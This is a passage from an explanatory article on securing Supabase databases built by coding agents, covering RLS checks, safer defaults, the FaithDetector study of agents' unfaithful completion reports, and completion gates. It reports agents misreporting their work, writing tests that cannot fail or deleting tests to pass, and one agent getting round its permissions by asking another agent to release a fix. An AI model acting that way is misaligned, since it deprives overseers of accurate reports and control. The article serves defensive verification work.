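Supabase's Security Advisor runs queries like these automatically. It inspects the live database and always gives the same result for the same settings. A developer can open it in the dashboard, and an agent can call it from the command line. The table shows Supabase's descriptions of its checks and how they apply to the to-do application with the older grants.

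| Fault | Query for RLS off | Security Advisor | Request that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off | Lists `todos` | Error (check 0013) | Ben reads `todos` |
| Policy written, but RLS off | Lists `todos` | Error (0013) and notice (0007) | Ben reads `todos` |
| RLS on, no policy | Finds nothing | Notice (0008) | Ana reads `todos` and gets an empty list |
| Policy with the condition `true` | Finds nothing | Warning (0024) | Ben reads `todos` |
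| Policy that admits anyone without a user ID | Finds nothing | No listed pattern matches | A visitor reads `todos` |
| View that bypasses the policies | Finds nothing | Error (0010) | Ben reads the view |

The fifth fault comes from the documentation of pgrls, a separate tool for checking policies. The condition, adapted to `todos`, is `auth.uid() is null or user_id = auth.uid()`. A visitor has no user ID, so the first half is true for every row, even though the condition looks like an ownership rule. pgrls has a rule for this case, and a team can set the tool to automatically block a change that breaks the rule.

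No tool can determine from a policy alone whether data should be public. React Doctor, which scans SQL files, is designed to accept policies that let everyone read and flag only those that let everyone write. It would pass a policy that shows all of Ana's tasks to strangers. Supabase's check warns about such policies and lists public tables, such as a blog's posts, as a known source of false alarms. Warning seems the better choice for a vibe coder, who can dismiss a false alarm about a blog more easily than discover an open table.

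Supabase publishes no detection rate for these checks. A team could measure one by planting known faults in a set of databases and counting how many the Advisor finds. It would also need to count how many findings owners act on. In a review of its 2025 security changes, Supabase (2026) says that it emails project owners when a table has RLS off and sends weekly summaries of the Advisor's findings. Many of the open tables in UpGuard's later scan still had no RLS, so alerts evidently don't get every table fixed.

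Clearing a warning doesn't prove that the access rules are correct. One of the Advisor's help pages gives an example in which employees should see only the records of lower-grade colleagues in their own department. The suggested repair replaces two policies with one, but it joins the conditions with `or` and reverses the comparison of grades. Employees could see the records of everyone in their department, plus those of everyone in the company at their own grade or above. An agent that copied this repair would clear the warning about multiple policies and leave the records exposed.

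### Safer defaults

Platforms can also reduce what a skipped setting exposes. According to Supabase, its older defaults date from a time when a person reviewed each database change and turned on RLS during the review. The new default grants, described earlier, do not depend on that review.

In 2025 Supabase also added support for event triggers, which run a function whenever a particular kind of command changes the database. With one click, a developer can set up a trigger that enables RLS on every new table, including tables an agent creates with SQL. Supabase planned to stop turning on GraphQL, the second generated interface, for new projects from 18 May 2026. In June it changed the default grants in its local development tools to match those in new cloud projects, according to a code change recorded by Coveralls (2026). Without that change, an application built by an agent could have worked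 on a laptop but failed once deployed.

These defaults make a missed setting noticeable. With the event trigger, a table that the agent forgot to protect has RLS on and no policy, so the to-do list comes back empty and somebody has to fix it. The agent still has to write the right policy, though, and a policy of `true`, which allows access to every row, would also make the list work again.

Developers can undo the new grants just as easily. Supabase provides commands that restore the old behaviour for applications that break after developers opt in. One grants all four operations on every table in the public schema to `anon`, including tables that had narrower grants. Supabase tells developers to revoke access to private tables afterwards, but an agent fixing a "permission denied" error could easily skip this step once the application works.

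Supabase has not reported any measured effect of the new defaults on exposures. The nearest evidence is its test of its own guide, in which the agent's leftover write grants disappeared after a rewrite. The company could learn more by comparing projects created shortly before and after 30 May. Because it planned to phase in the new defaults over several weeks, it may also have projects of the same age with different defaults. Any early benefit should appear only in new tables.

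### Comparing the report with the transcript

A developer can't use requests and queries to check whether the agent told the truth. That requires comparing the completion report with the transcript. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It checks for false reports but doesn't look for skipped settings.

FaithDetector receives the agent's complete report and the relevant part of the transcript before it, but nothing from afterwards, such as a developer's objection or the agent's admission. It picks out the claims that the transcript can confirm or contradict, checks each one, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving evidence and a reason. It uses the researchers' four categories of unfaithful claim to guide the comparison.

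In one session, an agent reported building an "infinite scroll" list, which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the saved code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the baseline found nothing clearly wrong.

In the baseline, the same model received the same report and transcript, but only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. The researchers ran both methods on 419 reports. They scored 2,356 claims from 409 of them, using their own labels as the correct answers.

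| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its flags that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

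An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so the rarer kind counts as much as the common one. Only about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, so a tool that labeled every claim faithful would be correct for about 80% of them, but its F1 for unfaithful claims would be zero and its macro-F1 about 44%.

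FaithDetector outperformed the baseline by 12.64 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49). Based on the published rates, FaithDetector caught about 420 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms, while the baseline caught about 290 and raised about 80.

The result doesn't show that the categories caused the improvement, because FaithDetector also checks the report claim by claim, while the baseline could stop after finding one or two problems. A fairer test would give the baseline the same procedure without the categories. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output.

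FaithDetector raises some false alarms because it applies a stricter standard than the researchers did. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent never checked for the file. A developer might prefer the stricter standard for claims about access rules.

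### Reading the report itself

Even a perfect detector of false claims would miss insecure systems, because it checks only the claims in the report. It would miss a gap that the agent didn't disclose. It would also pass a report that accurately describes a new ownership policy when an older policy still gives everyone access.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the report and the work separately. They also point out that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out, since an agent that writes only "Done" is hard to contradict.

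One proposal is that agents state, with each claim of success, what they checked, under which conditions, and what they did not check. For the to-do application, a useful report might read: "A visitor's request to read `todos` returned error 42501. I have not tested whether Ben can read Ana's tasks." A developer can then repeat the first test and run the second. Nobody has tested whether such reports help developers make better decisions.

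OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises reviewers not to approve an agent's changes based on its summary alone. Agents often edit files outside the task, and a reviewer who has just read a description of the requested change tends to overlook the other edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure with coding agents, though it gives no figures.

### Completion gates

In the agent loop, the model's final message normally ends the work. With a completion gate, software outside the model runs a set of tests, and the task counts as done only if they pass. If they fail, the agent gets the results and continues. For the to-do application, the gate could run the three outside requests and the query for tables without RLS.

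Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test. He would choose the end-to-end test first, which follows a user through a whole task, such as buying something in a shop. He argues that these tests are hard to fool because the feature either works or doesn't. This is true of features but not of protections, since the one-account test of the to-do application is also an end-to-end test and passes even when the table is unprotected. The gate needs a test in which Ben tries to reach Ana's tasks and fails.

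Property tests suit access rules well. The developer states a rule that must always hold, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. In a task-sharing app, the rule could be that no user ever receives another user's task unless it is shared with them. The program would create users and tasks, share, edit and delete the tasks in random order, and check the rule after each step. This could find a fault that appears only after a user stops sharing a list.

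Osmani's third kind, the differential test, sends the same inputs to the old and new versions of a system and compares the results. It would reveal a policy that an agent lost while moving a database. But if the old database was open, the test would still pass if the new one were open too.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes the gates Anthropic uses in its own development. Several agents review every proposed code change, each looking for a narrow type of problem, and ordinary code scanners also run. A further round tests rules such as "user A can never read user B's data" and can trigger a manual review. People must approve changes to some codebases. For the others, they check a sample of the automated approvals, paying more attention to risky code.

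Permissions have to enforce a gate, because an agent may find a way around an instruction. Clinton describes an agent that investigated incidents but couldn't change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent that could change code to release a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. An agent can also bypass a gate if it can edit the gate's tests or publish without running them.

#### Measured effects and recommendations

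Most of this advice has little measurement behind it.

| Source | Measured | Recommended without a measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 12.64 points above the baseline's | Checking reports before delivery; stating the evidence for each claim |
| Osmani | A separate grader raised task success by up to 10 points in internal tests on generating structured files | End-to-end, property and differential tests |
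| Clinton | Changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%; automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents | Narrow reviewers; a gate before merging; human sampling |
| OWASP | Nothing | Hand-written security tests; full review of changes; a human owner for each change |

None of these figures measures how often the checks prevent exposures. Osmani's "up to 10 points" is the best result, on a task unrelated to access rules. Clinton's rise in comments doesn't measure how many faults the reviewers found. His estimate that a third of past bugs were catchable is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it is based on bugs that were already known, doesn't separate security faults from others, and comes from the company that sells the reviewing model.

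The outside requests are worth making regardless of these figures, because if Ben's request returns Ana's task, the table is open. No one has measured how often teams that make this check a condition of release still ship an open table.

### Tests that prove nothing

An agent that must pass a check may write a test that can't fail. It could test an empty table, replace the database with a mock that denies every request, or count a missing required value (PostgreSQL error 23502) as proof that access was denied. OWASP says agents also get failing test suites to pass by deleting tests or weakening their conditions. It concludes that tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance, and tells developers to write authentication and authorisation tests by hand.

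A developer who can't write such tests can still check one by breaking the protection on purpose. On a test copy with tasks in it, they could run:

```sql
create policy "deliberate fault" on public.todos
for select to authenticated using (true);
```

Ben can now read Ana's tasks, so the gate should fail. If it passes, the test isn't detecting that access, whoever wrote it. The developer then needs to remove the policy and keep the test file where the agent can't edit it. Clinton's team tests its reviewing agents in a similar way, by trying to get malicious changes past them.

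### Reviewers with the same blind spot

A second model may miss whatever the first one missed, especially if both come from the same company. Clinton claims that Anthropic's narrow reviewers don't share biases and blind spots, but he gives no evidence. If he is wrong, adding reviewers helps much less. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if they missed the same faults.

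FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the baseline, which used the same model, found 60%. This suggests that some blind spots come from the procedure rather than the model, so a narrower task may help even without a different model. A team could measure how much it helps by planting faults in code and counting those that every reviewer misses.

A gate doesn't need a second model to check a question that has a definite answer. A fixed script can send Ben's request and check whether the response contains Ana's task. Models are more useful for finding faults that nobody thought to write a script for.

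### Knowing which protections to test for

Even a perfect script checks only the protections that somebody thought of. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) reports a test for skipped settings and other faults in code by three Claude models. The researchers first searched 16 builds for four kinds of defect, including publicly accessible storage and passwords stored without proper protection. The search raised ten alarms, all of them false. The researchers suspected the list rather than the code, so they wrote a longer list, searched the same files again, and found defects. In one build, the default settings would have deleted a database without a final backup when someone shut the system down, although the production settings were safe.

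For access rules, a team can reduce the problem by listing what to allow and having the gate reject everything else. The to-do application with its notice board has two tables. A visitor, an ordinary user and the owner or administrator could each try to read, add, change and delete rows in both tables, which makes 24 combinations. The developer marks the few that should work, in plain terms such as "visitors may read notices". A script tests all 24 and fails if any unmarked one succeeds. If an agent adds a third table, all its combinations start out forbidden, so nobody has to remember that it needs protection.

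A list of who may read which table doesn't cover login limits or security headers. For those, a developer needs a checklist from someone who knows the field, and the 16 builds show that much depends on which items it includes.
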